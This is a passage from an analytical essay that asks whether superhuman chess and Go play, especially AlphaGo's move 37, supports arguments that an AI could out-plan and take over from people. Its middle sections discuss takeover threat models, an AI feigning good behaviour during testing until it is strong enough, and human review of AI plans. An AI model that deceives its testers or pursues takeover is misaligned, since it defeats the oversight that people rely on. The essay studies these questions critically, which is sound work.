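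Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, quotes Vinge's remark and applies it to Deep Blue. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, presents the general version as a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be just as smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence as smarter than any person.

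The conclusion of this proof follows mostly from the definition, and it is only that a person can't predict every decision, though they may still predict many. A decent club player guesses many of a grandmaster's moves, because the best move is often obvious, and loses because of the others. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* also limits the claim to prediction without a machine's help, since anyone with a copy of a chess program can run it and see what it plays.

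Arbital disagrees with Vinge about how much is beyond understanding. Under Vingean uncertainty, people cannot predict a more capable agent's exact actions but still have well-founded expectations about the outcome. For example, as people become more confident in a chess program's strength, they become less sure of its next move and more sure that it will win. Yampolskiy collects bolder forecasts. Nick Bostrom thought people could predict that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and Michael Nielsen proposed using the laws of physics to rule out some futures.

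### Predicting the result but not the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence*, an October 2008 post, Yudkowsky imagined Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky was too weak a player to tell their levels apart, so in any position he would guess the same move for both. He concluded that his belief that Kasparov was better was a prediction about how the game would end, in one of the vast number of positions that count as wins for Kasparov. A draw or a win for Mr. G would count against the belief.

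Yudkowsky compared this to getting a lift to the airport from a friend in an unfamiliar city. He can't guess any of the turns, but he is confident enough of arriving to get into the car. He doesn't even need to know where the journey starts, but he must know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough, and knows the city.

One commenter saw nothing mysterious in predicting an outcome without predicting the steps towards it, and gave a thermostat as an example. Nobody can say when the heating will come on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the thermostat will respond to these and keep the room at about 20 °C. A friend driving to a known destination also adjusts, taking another street if roadworks block one, so not knowing the route adds little uncertainty about where the friend will end up.

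Chess ratings put numbers on the difference. By the Elo formula, a lead of 700 points gives the stronger side an expected score of about 98%. Draws count as half, so the weaker side avoids defeat in at most 3.5% of games. Now suppose that an observer has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the stronger side's moves, and that the guesses are independent. The chance of guessing a hundred in a row is

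(1/4)^100 ≈ 6 × 10^−61

or about 6 in 10^61. The observer can be nearly certain of the result and still have no realistic hope of predicting the game. Better guessing doesn't help much. An observer who got nine moves in ten right would predict all hundred only about once in 38,000 games.

### When a surprise is a sign of skill

*Expected Creative Surprises*, which Yudkowsky posted the same month, goes further. Against a stronger player, he wrote, "the more the player's actual action surprises me, the more confident I become" of losing. A commenter objected that an opponent who picks moves at random is just as hard to predict, and each absurd move makes the observer more confident of winning. Surprise therefore strengthens whatever expectation the observer already had.

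Arbital makes the comparison more precise with an imaginary program called RandomBlue. In each position, an observer assigns a probability to every move Deep Blue might make, and RandomBlue picks its move at random according to those probabilities. The observer is then exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but RandomBlue plays much worse. Suppose the observer can't always tell a blunder from a deep idea, and so gives 2% of the probability in each position to losing blunders that Deep Blue would avoid. Over 40 moves, RandomBlue would play at least one of these blunders with probability 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55%.

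The observer's beliefs here are odd because the moves of a game determine its result. An observer with unlimited computing power could not give the two programs identical move probabilities and different chances of winning. Real observers can do this because they cannot work through all the games their probabilities allow. Their confidence in Deep Blue has to come from something other than analysing its moves.

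The observer also can't tell which program is playing from a surprising move, since both were equally likely to make it, but can tell from the results of games. Suppose that Deep Blue would beat the observer in 98% of games and RandomBlue in 10%, and that the observer initially considers the two equally likely to be the opponent. After one defeat, Deep Blue is about ten times as likely as RandomBlue to be the opponent. After three in a row, it is more than 900 times as likely.

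By the time AlphaGo played move 37, it had beaten Fan Hui five times and Lee Sedol once, so observers had reason to take the surprising move as a sign of strength. With no such record, a mistake would have been the better guess. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that an AI can be less competent than a person overall and still be unpredictable, if it searches among options that people have difficulty with. It suggests that most anecdotes about surprising behavior by algorithms fit this description.

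A predictable outcome doesn't prove skill either. Another commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* observed that a pinball's path is very hard to calculate, yet everyone knows it will end in the hole at the bottom. People who replied said that a pinball and a chess player differ in what they do when something gets in the way. A ball that reaches a blocked hole stays there, and water doesn't flow uphill first so it can run farther down later. A chess player whose plan fails looks for another one, and may give up a piece to make it work.

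### Efficiency and the stock market

Observers react differently to Deep Blue and RandomBlue because they trust Deep Blue's judgement over their own. They treat it as instrumentally efficient, as Yudkowsky at first treated AlphaGo. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* makes the condition exact. It holds relative to an observer and within some domain if, for every option *a* that the observer can think of,

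U(agent's choice) ≥ U(a)

where U is the expected value of an option by the agent's own goals. Suppose that the observer thinks *x* is the best move and an efficient program plays *z*. Then *x* was worse than it looked, or *z* was better. If RandomBlue plays *z*, the observer learns nothing about either move.

Yudkowsky and Arbital both compare efficiency to stock prices. Share prices often make large moves that look obvious afterwards. But anyone who claims to reliably predict 10% changes in large American companies' share prices a month ahead is almost certainly mistaken, because other traders would already have acted on the pattern and removed it. Likewise, an agent can make mistakes and still be efficient, as long as the observer can't pick them out. Yudkowsky pointed out that people used to explain a chess program's moves by the program's habits, such as moving its queen too often. With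 a modern program, a person can do no better than ask which move will in fact lead to a win.

The comparison with markets is inexact. Stock markets estimate prices, but nobody can get one to design a nuclear reactor. Companies do choose strategies, but they aren't efficient. A company's share price sometimes jumps when it dismisses its chief executive, which suggests that investors had recognised a mistake the company had let continue. Arbital says that no agent is efficient relative to all people outside very limited domains, and that even chess programs have not reached the point where every apparent mistake must be secretly clever. Yudkowsky's 2016 essay held that chess programs had reached that point, but both sources say that an ordinary player should treat such a program as efficient.

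If an obvious defence would stop a certain attack, an efficient AI would notice that too and try something else, so pointing out the defence doesn't show that the AI would fail. But efficiency doesn't guarantee success. A perfect chess player with only a king will still lose to a competent one with a king and queen, because none of its options wins.

Takeover arguments don't need an assumption as strong as efficiency. A commenter on the Arbital entry wrote that very few arguments about superintelligence depend on it, and someone conceded in reply that it is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires.

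### A contest with no record

The 98% in the chess example came from rated games. In a Yudkowsky story quoted in *as if chess moves could ever have an objective quality* (apriiori, 2025), a character describes an Elo gap as the sum of many small differences in skill. Most of these differences favor the same player, and each is weighted by how often the relevant positions arise in practice. So a rating summarizes past results under familiar conditions. It can predict a match between two players who have never met, but only because both have played other people in the same pool.

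Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, describes a fair way to establish which of two players is better. They play repeatedly and swap roles, in case the game favours one role, and the better player is the one with the higher expected payoff however long the series goes on. Ismail thinks 20 repetitions might be enough for a chess match between a person and a machine, and that backgammon would need more. A player who wins 90% of games would win 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so 29 straight wins are good evidence of a winning rate above 90%.

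AI and humanity have no such record. They have never fought for control of the future, they have no common opponents, and it isn't clear what would count as repeating a contest under the same conditions. If the takeover argument is right, there would be no further contests after humanity's first defeat. Ismail adds that outside games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, the word "superhuman" is hard to apply and depends partly on expert judgement.

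The best substitute for the record would be contests over parts of the problem, in which AI systems and skilled people try to break into the same computer networks, persuade the same audiences or outmanoeuvre each other in business. People can repeat such contests and lose them without disaster. They would still need an argument that an AI that wins the parts would also win the whole, since a player can be excellent at openings and endgames and still lose in the middle game.

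Yampolskiy quotes a looser, historical argument that people of the tenth century could not have contained those of the twentieth, although both were biologically the same, and that nobody has good reason to think the present generation is the first to know all the relevant laws of nature. This is a reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't separate the effect of knowing more from that of having more machines and people.

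Theory can also help. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* examines how much more capable than people AI could become, and what time and resources that would take. Good answers would show whether a gap in ability like the one between chess players is possible in the real world. An AI's design can also provide evidence. Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win because they had written its criterion for choosing moves. It is harder to know the goal of a system that learns its behaviour in training, and his friend's goal was one of the things Yudkowsky needed to know in the car example.

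All of this could justify expecting a much more capable AI to win a conflict with people. It probably doesn't justify a figure like 98%, which depends on thousands of games between players of known strength.

### The charge that nobody could refute it

Critics say the claim about unimaginable plans is worse than uncertain, because nothing could count against it. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, November 2025) makes this charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It says the book's title would lead anyone to expect a book full of evidence, and that the evidence isn't there. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* similarly calls the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that rests on "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

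The charge that the claim can't be disproved is partly right. "There is a plan that would work" says that something exists, so one example would prove it, but no number of failed searches can disprove it unless the searchers can check every possibility. Chess players can test such a claim by playing the game. A takeover attempt would also be a test, so the claim about AI has content, but nobody could run that test safely.

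In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher examines a similar argument in Bostrom's work. Some critics had proposed testing an AI in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaved well. Bostrom replied that a clever AI with bad goals would behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. Danaher compares this reply to sceptical theism. When atheists cite suffering that seems pointless, sceptical theists answer that God may have reasons beyond human understanding. In both cases, the limits of human understanding keep people from inferring how things are from how they seem.

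Danaher sees two ways to take the comparison. One is to reject the reasoning as absurd, because if good behaviour never counts as evidence of safety, a self-driving car might already be biding its time. The other is to accept the reasoning, in which case even Bostrom isn't worried enough and people should stop AI research at once. Danaher, who is sympathetic to concern about AI, concludes that the debate needs a clearer standard for which possibilities to take seriously.

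The dilemma is less severe if evidence comes in degrees. Suppose that experts search for a way an AI could take over and find none. If no plan exists, they were bound to come back empty-handed. If one does exist, let *m* be the probability that they would miss it. Then by Bayes' rule

odds that a plan exists, after the search = odds before × m

| Chance that the experts miss an existing plan (m) | Starting from 50% | Starting from 5% |
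|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 2.6% |
| 95% | 49% | 4.8% |

The bottom row gives the reply to critics of the takeover argument. If experts would almost certainly miss the plan, then their failure to see how an AI would win is very weak evidence of safety. But that failure never raises the probability of a takeover. Someone who began at 5% has no reason to move to 50%, however limited human imagination is.

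So defenders of the argument would have to concede that the appeal to unimaginable plans only protects a conclusion they must reach in some other way. They would also have to say what would lower their confidence. People can partly measure *m* by asking specialists to list every way to defeat a security system, then counting how many of a stronger attacker's successful methods were missing from the list. If the lists stayed nearly complete as attackers improved, that would count against the argument from surprise.

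If this argument is right, sceptics would have to stop demanding a detailed account of how AI would win before they take the danger seriously. A beginner should expect to lose to Kasparov even if no one can explain how he will win. Sceptics would also have to accept that refuting one scenario among many does little to reduce the total risk, and that their own confidence that people would stay in control is also a forecast, with no track record of such contests to support it.

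## Were the moves beyond human understanding?

Chess and Go players often fail to predict each other's good moves, but they usually understand them soon afterwards. Some arguments that AI could take over require only that people fail to predict its strategies. In others, the AI's strategies are too advanced for people to understand even after studying them.

Surprising moves come in three grades. A move is unforeseen if nobody thought of it in advance. It is unappreciated if experts can't tell that it is good even after seeing it on the board, and unexplainable if no amount of teaching would let them see why it is good. Yudkowsky's term "strong cognitive uncontainability" applies only to moves that are at least unappreciated. His eleventh-century reader could not see how an air conditioner would cool a house but would have understood after a course in physics, so the air conditioner was not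 unexplainable.

With enough time or a good teacher, someone checking an AI's plan could come to see an unappreciated danger, but never an unexplainable one.

Move 37 was unforeseen, and many experts did not appreciate it at first. Michael Redmond, commentating in English, put the stone on his display board and then moved it, as if it had to be a mistake. DeepMind's staff in London also struggled to explain it. In the interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver says that people now find the move reasonable and that it has become part of Go knowledge.

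### How a stronger program rates move 37

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by self-play and is stronger than any human player. David Wu, its main developer and a strong amateur player, considers move 37 less exotic than its reputation suggests. A recent version of KataGo's network gives the move a probability of about 25% before any search. AlphaGo's figure was one in ten thousand.

AlphaGo's prior reflected human habits, while KataGo's came from training on its own searches, as AlphaZero's did. A move's prior strongly affects how soon the search tries it. In the invented position with moves A and B, the search first tries B after some 58,000 simulations if B's prior is one in ten thousand, but after three if B's prior is 25% and A's is 75%.

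Wu also reports that KataGo's estimate of who is winning hardly changes around move 37. Lee's reply was fine, and both players had other options that were about equally good. On this evidence, move 37 was one of several good options and did not decide the game. That counts against Demis Hassabis's description of the move as decisive, although a stone can prove useful a hundred moves later even if other moves would have been just as good. KataGo's estimate also assumes strong play by both sides afterwards, so it would not reflect any extra difficulty Lee had with an unfamiliar position.

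Lee lost the game, but he answered move 37 well even though it was new to him. Finding a good reply can be easier than understanding the idea behind a move, because a player only has to compare a few sensible replies. This is mildly encouraging for people facing a cleverer opponent.

Wu thinks that looking further ahead than people had little to do with how AlphaGo found move 37. The move, a shoulder hit, starts no fight that the players must work out exactly, and strong players can easily see the likely replies and the shapes that result. The hard part is judging whether those shapes will be worth having over the next 50 or 100 moves, given the rest of the board. Neither people nor machines can calculate that, because even with only three plausible choices at each turn, the next 50 moves could go in about 7 × 10^23 ways. Players have to judge the shapes by feel, and in 2016 professionals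 did not feel that this exchange was good.

AlphaGo did need its search to overcome the low prior, but that search itself relied heavily on the value network's judgement.

According to Wu, programs are furthest ahead of people in calm positions like this one, where many moves are playable and the differences between them are small. Programs are weakest at long forcing sequences that need exact calculation, where they are still better than people on average but top professionals occasionally outcalculate them. He says it is unheard of for a person to outplay them through better long-term judgement. A person may lose to this kind of opponent through a long series of slightly better moves, without seeing a brilliant one.

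Wu doubts that anyone could usefully explain move 37 in words. The move rests on a general preference for some positions over others, and he suspects that a neat explanation would satisfy people's curiosity without giving the real reason. Wu does not put the move in a category of its own, though his view may sound like the unexplainable grade. Top professionals also find moves by intuition that most strong amateurs would not consider. If professionals now have a better feeling for such positions, he thinks it comes mostly from practice with programs rather than conscious reasoning.

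People often can't explain their ordinary skills. Few can say how they recognise a friend's face, but people don't conclude from this that faces are beyond human understanding. A fairer test of whether a move is beyond human understanding is whether people can learn, by any method, to find others like it.

### What Go players learned

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. The researchers compared each move with the one KataGo would choose. A move's score is 100 minus the difference in winning chances between the two. If KataGo's choice would give a 55% chance of winning and the professional's 52%, the professional's move scores 97.

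The quality of professional play changed little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after superhuman programs arrived. Professionals also became more adventurous. In each game, Shin and colleagues identified the first move that made the sequence of play differ from every earlier game in the records. That move tends to come later as the records grow, but it suddenly came earlier after the programs arrived.

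The new moves improved more than the others did. The table shows the average quality of moves, in percentage points of winning chances, relative to ordinary moves played before the programs appeared. The figures come from the study's regression, which controls for the player and the stage of the game.

| | Before superhuman programs | After |
|---|---|---|
| First new move of a game | −0.61 | +0.50 |
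| All other moves | 0 | +0.60 |

Before the programs, the move that left the known path was about 0.6 points worse than other moves. Afterwards it was only about 0.1 points worse.

Copying could produce much of this pattern without any understanding, and Go players do copy. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) describes how, in 1996, Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, criticised a fashionable eighth move. The move had a respectable record but vanished from professional play soon afterwards.

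Shin and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis in ways that should weaken the effect of copying. They dropped the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the rest showed a similar improvement. They also found improvement in moves 21 to 50, although by move 21, 99% of games no longer match any earlier game. Players also got better at answering an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred line, when a memorised sequence would have run out. Shin and colleagues then added 600,000 computer moves to the older records, so that a novelty copied from a program would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty barely changed.

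One weakness of the study is that it relies on KataGo to score the moves. Players who train with programs may learn to play in the programs' style, and their moves would then score well even if they were no better. KataGo also misjudges some positions, which has let much weaker opponents beat it. But KataGo is so much stronger than any professional overall that most of the measured improvement is probably real.

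Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, describe a study in which Go players in the Korean army who had no access to the new programs did not improve significantly, while others with access did. This is better evidence than a before-and-after comparison, which can't establish the cause. Bilalić and colleagues also report that Choi and colleagues found little change in the quality of play until a free program using the new methods came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

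Professionals had the records of AlphaGo's games from March 2016, but these do not seem to have been enough to improve their play. The improvement came when they had a program they could use to analyze any position they liked.

Openings changed too, though less than players' accounts might suggest. Silver says that professionals now study corner sequences that AlphaGo Zero invented, and that these have become the norm in top competitions. Wu agrees that many corner sequences have become much more or less popular, but thinks that fast, consistent feedback on mistakes has helped players more.

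Beheim studied 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024 and did not find a revolution in openings. The variety of first and second moves rose moderately after AlphaGo. The year-to-year change in those moves spiked in 2018, then fell back to its earlier level. A map of play over the first 50 moves showed that existing families of openings expanded somewhat and no new ones appeared. Players had changed their openings more in the early 1930s, when young professionals including Go Seigen and Kitani Minoru experimented with radically new ones.

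Human players may already have been moving towards the programs' style. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* cites a replay of 300 years of human games, in which an algorithm similar to AlphaGo Zero chose the same move as the human player increasingly often in more recent games. The rate of matching moves rose steeply from 2017, when players gained access to such an algorithm. If strong human and machine play converge in this way, at least part of what AlphaGo found continued what people were already learning.

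### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

Researchers can also examine a program's internal workings for ideas that people would recognise. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) did this with a version of AlphaZero trained without human games. Vladimir Kramnik, world champion from 2000 to 2007, co-wrote the paper.

They ran up to 100,000 chess positions through the network and recorded the numbers that each layer produced. For each human concept, such as whether a player can capture the enemy queen, they then fitted a simple formula:

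g(z) = w · z + b

Here *z* is the list of numbers from one layer, *w* is a list of weights and *b* is a constant. For yes-or-no concepts, a further step turned the result into a probability. If the formula predicts the concept well in positions that weren't used to fit it, that layer contains the information in an easily readable form.

Many human concepts turned up, most of them after about 32,000 of the million training steps. McGrath and colleagues also worked out how much each kind of piece contributed to AlphaZero's estimate of the result. After 128,000 steps, these values were close to the ones in chess textbooks. Kramnik studied games between successive versions of AlphaZero before he saw any of the other results. He described its progress in terms familiar to chess players: it learned the value of the pieces, then the importance of king safety, and then which attacks would succeed.

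These methods can find only the concepts that researchers think to look for. They show that a layer contains information, but not that AlphaZero uses it to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues also used an automatic method to find patterns in the network without starting from human concepts, and most of the patterns in the later layers remained unexplained. As AlphaZero became stronger, its network matched Stockfish's measure of threats less closely.

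In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) found a similar divide in another chess network of grandmaster strength. Its early layers encoded human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. They call the deeper representations alien. The drop could mean that the deeper layers represent ideas people would struggle to grasp, or that they combine familiar concepts to choose a move, which makes the individual concepts harder to detect.

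### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract chess ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked, and teach them to four grandmasters who had all held the world title. They cite move 37 as a prominent example of knowledge that only a machine had.

Their method begins with AlphaZero's search, which produces a line of play it prefers and others it rejects. They looked for a list of weights *v* that satisfies

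v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at each step, where z⁺ holds the network's internal numbers along the preferred line and z⁻ holds those along a rejected one. Many lists of weights may do this, so they chose one that was as sparse as possible, with most of its entries at or near zero. The result stands for something that is more strongly present in the good line than in the bad ones. A single idea should fit many positions, so they searched for others where the same *v* separated good lines from bad, and used these as puzzles.

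Most candidate ideas were useless or already familiar. Schut and colleagues kept only those that a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero did not know but could learn from examples, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the remainder because those ideas fit human games at least as well as AlphaZero's.

The grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles without help. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles and tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

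| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). They improved on eight of the 13 ideas, stayed level on three and did worse on two.

One of the puzzles shows the difficulty they faced. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a sensible central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, where it provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. This apparent waste of time matters a few moves later, when White gives up its queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better because the pawn's advance has exposed Black's king, and would be lost if the pawn had not moved.

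A world champion did not foresee the bishop move, but a paragraph is enough to explain it once someone has seen the whole line. The general idea that links this puzzle to others in its group is harder to state. Schut and colleagues could describe such ideas only roughly, and they warned that their descriptions might miss some of the depth. The grandmasters had to learn the ideas from examples, much as Wu thinks Go players learn from programs.

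The experiment was small, and no comparison group tried both sets of puzzles without studying the solutions in between. The second set may have been easier by chance. The grandmasters may also have just learned to expect odd-looking moves, though Schut and colleagues think they are less prone to this than weaker players. A more important limitation is that every idea had already passed a test of whether another network could learn it. The experiment therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's unfamiliar ideas, but not what share of them people can learn.

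It is also unclear how much such lessons improve results in real games. Magnus Carlsen, the world champion at the time, called AlphaZero his hero in June 2019 and said his playing style had changed greatly. But Bilalić and colleagues analysed 11.6 million moves by elite players and found no significant effect of neural-network programs on the best players so far. Those players had been training with very strong conventional programs since the 1990s, so they may have had less to gain than Go players did.

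### Understanding in time

No famous move from these games has turned out to be clearly unexplainable. This is only limited evidence that people can understand all of AlphaGo's ideas, because the moves they discuss and teach tend to be the ones they have made some sense of. Anything in AlphaGo Zero's play that nobody has learned would show up only as a remaining difference in strength. Beheim notes that no human Go player has been rated above 3,900, while DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero a rating of 5,185. With that gap, the Elo formula predicts that the human would score about one point in 1,600 games. This figure is rough because the ratings come from different pools of players, and part of the gap must come from AlphaGo Zero making fewer mistakes rather than having ideas that people lack. Even so, understanding a program's moves afterwards has not enabled anyone to play like it.

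Go players also learned under very favourable conditions. They could replay every game as often as they liked, and from 2017 they could use a program to analyse any alternative move. Their improvement took one to two years. A conflict over control of the future would offer no second game, and an AI trying to win it would have no reason to teach its opponents. People would have to see the point of a move while they could still respond. If a plan worked quickly enough, one they understood too late would be as dangerous as one they could never explain. During the second game in Seoul, professionals could not agree on who was ahead, although they had hours to study a position with no hidden information.

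People who review a plan before an AI carries it out are in a better position, closer to that of the grandmasters studying AlphaZero's solutions. They can take their time and ask to see the whole line. If most good strategies become intelligible once explained, as the bishop move did, such a review could catch many problems. But the grandmasters could trust what they saw, because AlphaZero's search had no reason to mislead them. They could also use the fixed rules of chess to check that each line led where the search predicted.

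## Does surprise within fixed rules tell us anything about the open world?

The fixed rules of chess let AlphaZero find its lines and let the grandmasters check them. Go and chess are fixed search spaces, meaning that the rules specify in advance every possible action, its effect and the test of success. The main objection to citing move 37 in a takeover argument is that the real world is not a fixed search space.

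Move 37 surprised people, even though anyone who knew the rules could have listed it among the roughly 325 empty points on the board. AlphaGo could also work out exactly how the board would look after the move and after any reply. Someone planning to gain power in the real world has no such list of options and can't be sure what any of them would do. If AlphaGo's originality depended on having the list and the certainty, we can't use it to predict what an AI without them would do. More computing power would help with a bigger game of the same kind, but might not help with a different kind of problem.

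### What the board supplied

AlphaGo's method used each of these features of Go at a particular step. AlphaZero used them in chess too, except that it had no fast playouts.

| What Go supplies | Where AlphaGo used it | What would go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| A complete list of legal moves | The policy network gives each move a probability | The search could never try a move missing from the list |
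| Known effects | Each step of a simulation adds a stone and removes any captured ones | Errors would build up along a line of play |
| A full view of the position | The networks take the whole board as input | The same view could fit several positions that need different moves |
| An exact simulator | Self-play and fast playouts run entirely inside computers | DeepMind would have to try out each line of play in the world |
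| An unambiguous win | The result of each game corrects the networks | Training would have no reliable result to learn from |
| Unlimited practice | The value network learns from 30 million separate games | The network would memorise games instead of learning to judge positions |
| An opponent who can't change the rules | The search considers only legal replies | The opponent's best reply could lie outside the tree |

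Given enough simulations, AlphaGo's search will try any move on its list, however unlikely, as long as the move's prior probability is above zero, but it will never try a move that isn't on the list.

Go differs from the open world in that its rules give the effect of every move. Having a complete list of possible actions doesn't set it apart, because an AI that acts only by typing has one too. A 100-character message on a keyboard with 50 keys can take about 8 × 10^169 forms, which is close to the 10^170 positions that Hassabis gives for Go. But no rulebook gives the effect of a message on the person who reads it.

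Several researchers discussed the limits of simulators in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Chelsea Finn, who was then using AI to control robot arms at Berkeley, observed that all the famous AI results came from settings "where you can perfectly simulate the world". A robot arm could learn some basic physics in simulation, but simulations missed the details of how surfaces touch, so the arm needed real practice to screw on a bottle cap. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, saw a huge difference between a true model of a complex reality and a model that a program has estimated. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, because "games are a very, very unusual thing."

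A chess program also relies on a full view of the board. It searches forward from the current position, but a negotiator doesn't know what the other side would accept, and so doesn't know the starting position. The blog post *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018) gives the example of a robot looking for someone's office in an unfamiliar building. The robot can't plan a route because it has no information about the corridors.

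DeepMind's results show how much practice mattered. When Silver and colleagues trained the value network on complete human games, its average squared error was 0.19 on those games but 0.37 on new ones. When they trained it on 30 million self-play games instead, the two errors were almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234. Playing 30 million games as long as the second game in Seoul, which lasted nearly five hours, would take about 17,000 years of continuous play.

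People usually finish a Go game by agreeing which stones are dead. Go programs instead train on rules written to be completely unambiguous, according to the Dwarkesh Podcast interview *Eric Jang*. Real goals are harder to score. Domingos's example is Tay, a Twitter chatbot that Microsoft released 13 days after move 37 to engage people. In his account, Tay discovered that racist insults did this best, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. This is a strange example for the objection, though, because Tay still found an unexpected strategy, even if its poorly chosen goal made that strategy one Microsoft didn't want.

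The rules of the match did not let Lee switch AlphaGo off or let AlphaGo stop Lee's clock. In a real conflict both sides would have more options, so it isn't obvious which would benefit if the rules could change. But AlphaGo's record is no evidence that a program can predict what people will do when they are free to abandon the game.

### Exploring rules and changing them

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity, which the mathematician du Sautoy explains in *Three Types of Creativity*, provides a more theoretical version of the objection. In his account, exploratory creativity pushes at the limits of a set of rules without breaking them. Combinational creativity joins ideas from different fields. Transformational creativity changes the rules or drops an assumption that everyone took for granted. Du Sautoy's mathematical example is the square root of minus one, which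 mathematicians introduced in the sixteenth century. He wonders whether a computer would have come up with it if all its data indicated that no number has a negative square.

By this standard move 37 was exploratory, because AlphaGo found it within the rules of Go without changing them. You On AI Field Guide's *Move 37* attributes this judgement to du Sautoy. In an interview for Goethe-Institut's *The Machine that Unleashes Our Creativity*, he also called the move new, surprising and valuable, which are Boden's three tests for creativity of any type.

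Being confined to exploration would not limit an AI much. Boden thinks exploration accounts for 97% of human creativity, and du Sautoy adds that computers excel at it. A plan can also be dangerous without transforming anything. Fraud and computer break-ins work within the laws of nature and, usually, with existing software.

It also isn't clear which rules should count. AlphaGo followed the rules of Go, but it broke with the teaching that a shoulder hit belongs on the third or fourth line. Du Sautoy describes many transformational moments as the dropping of a long-held assumption. Nobody can change the laws of nature, and the inventors of the aeroplane changed what people believed was possible by exploring laws that had always held. The more important difference between Go and the physical world is that Go players know all the rules of their game, while people know only some of the laws of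 nature.

Hassabis, who thinks AlphaGo's methods carry over to science, sets a higher standard for "true original invention". He would want an AI to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go, rather than find a new strategy within Go. This is hard mainly because no scoring rule settles whether a game is elegant. It is easier to tell whether someone has gained power, so an AI could fail Hassabis's test and still be good at gaining power, though it would need to know what its actions would do.

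### Small worlds and large ones

The statistician Leonard Savage drew a similar boundary around his own theory of rational choice, which he published in 1954. In Savage's theory, a person choosing an action *a* gives each possible state of the world *s* a probability p(s), gives each outcome a value u(a, s), and picks the action with the highest

Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

where the sum runs over all the states. The person therefore needs a complete list of states and must know what each action would lead to in each one.

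Savage used two proverbs to distinguish small worlds from large ones, according to *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds* (Binmore, 2007). People in a small world can always look before they leap, while people in a large world have to cross some bridges when they come to them. Savage thought it would be "preposterous" to use his decision theory outside small worlds, according to *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Binmore, 2017). Binmore, an economist, considers a game a small world "almost by definition". His example of a large world is science, because nobody can guess what possibilities later scientists will take seriously. He doesn't think anyone would blame Newton for failing to consider that speeds near the speed of light don't simply add.

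In Fractal's *Human decision making in the time of growing automation*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer expects AI to do well in stable situations, such as chess and Go, where tomorrow will probably resemble today, and worse in ill-defined ones. But something can be stable without being well understood, as with the laws of physics, which people don't fully know.

In a large world, where some outcomes can't be foreseen, no one can prove that a plan is the best one. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer, who can show that no other design for a can would use less tin, with an aircraft maker, who can't foresee everything a flight-control system will encounter. Aircraft makers still build systems that work. An AI in conflict with people would likewise need only a plan good enough to win.

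A world is "small" if the list of possibilities is complete, however long it is. Go has 10^170 positions, so no player can work out the consequences of every move. But the professionals who misjudged move 37 already knew every rule that bore on it, and enough calculation would have shown them whether it was good. In a large world, people also lack facts that calculation can't supply, and someone has to observe or experiment to find them.

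AlphaGo is therefore good evidence that machines can become much better than people at working out the consequences of what they know, but it is no evidence that they are better at discovering facts. Real problems require both abilities in different proportions. Finding a flaw in published software is more like finding move 37 than discovering a law of physics, because the flaw follows from code that anyone can read.

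### Planning without the rules

DeepMind soon built a program that could plan without being given the rules. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero. AlphaZero's search had used the rules to work out the next position, to list the legal moves and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero's search uses a learned model with three parts:

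s = h(observations)

(r, s′) = g(s, a)

(p, v) = f(s)

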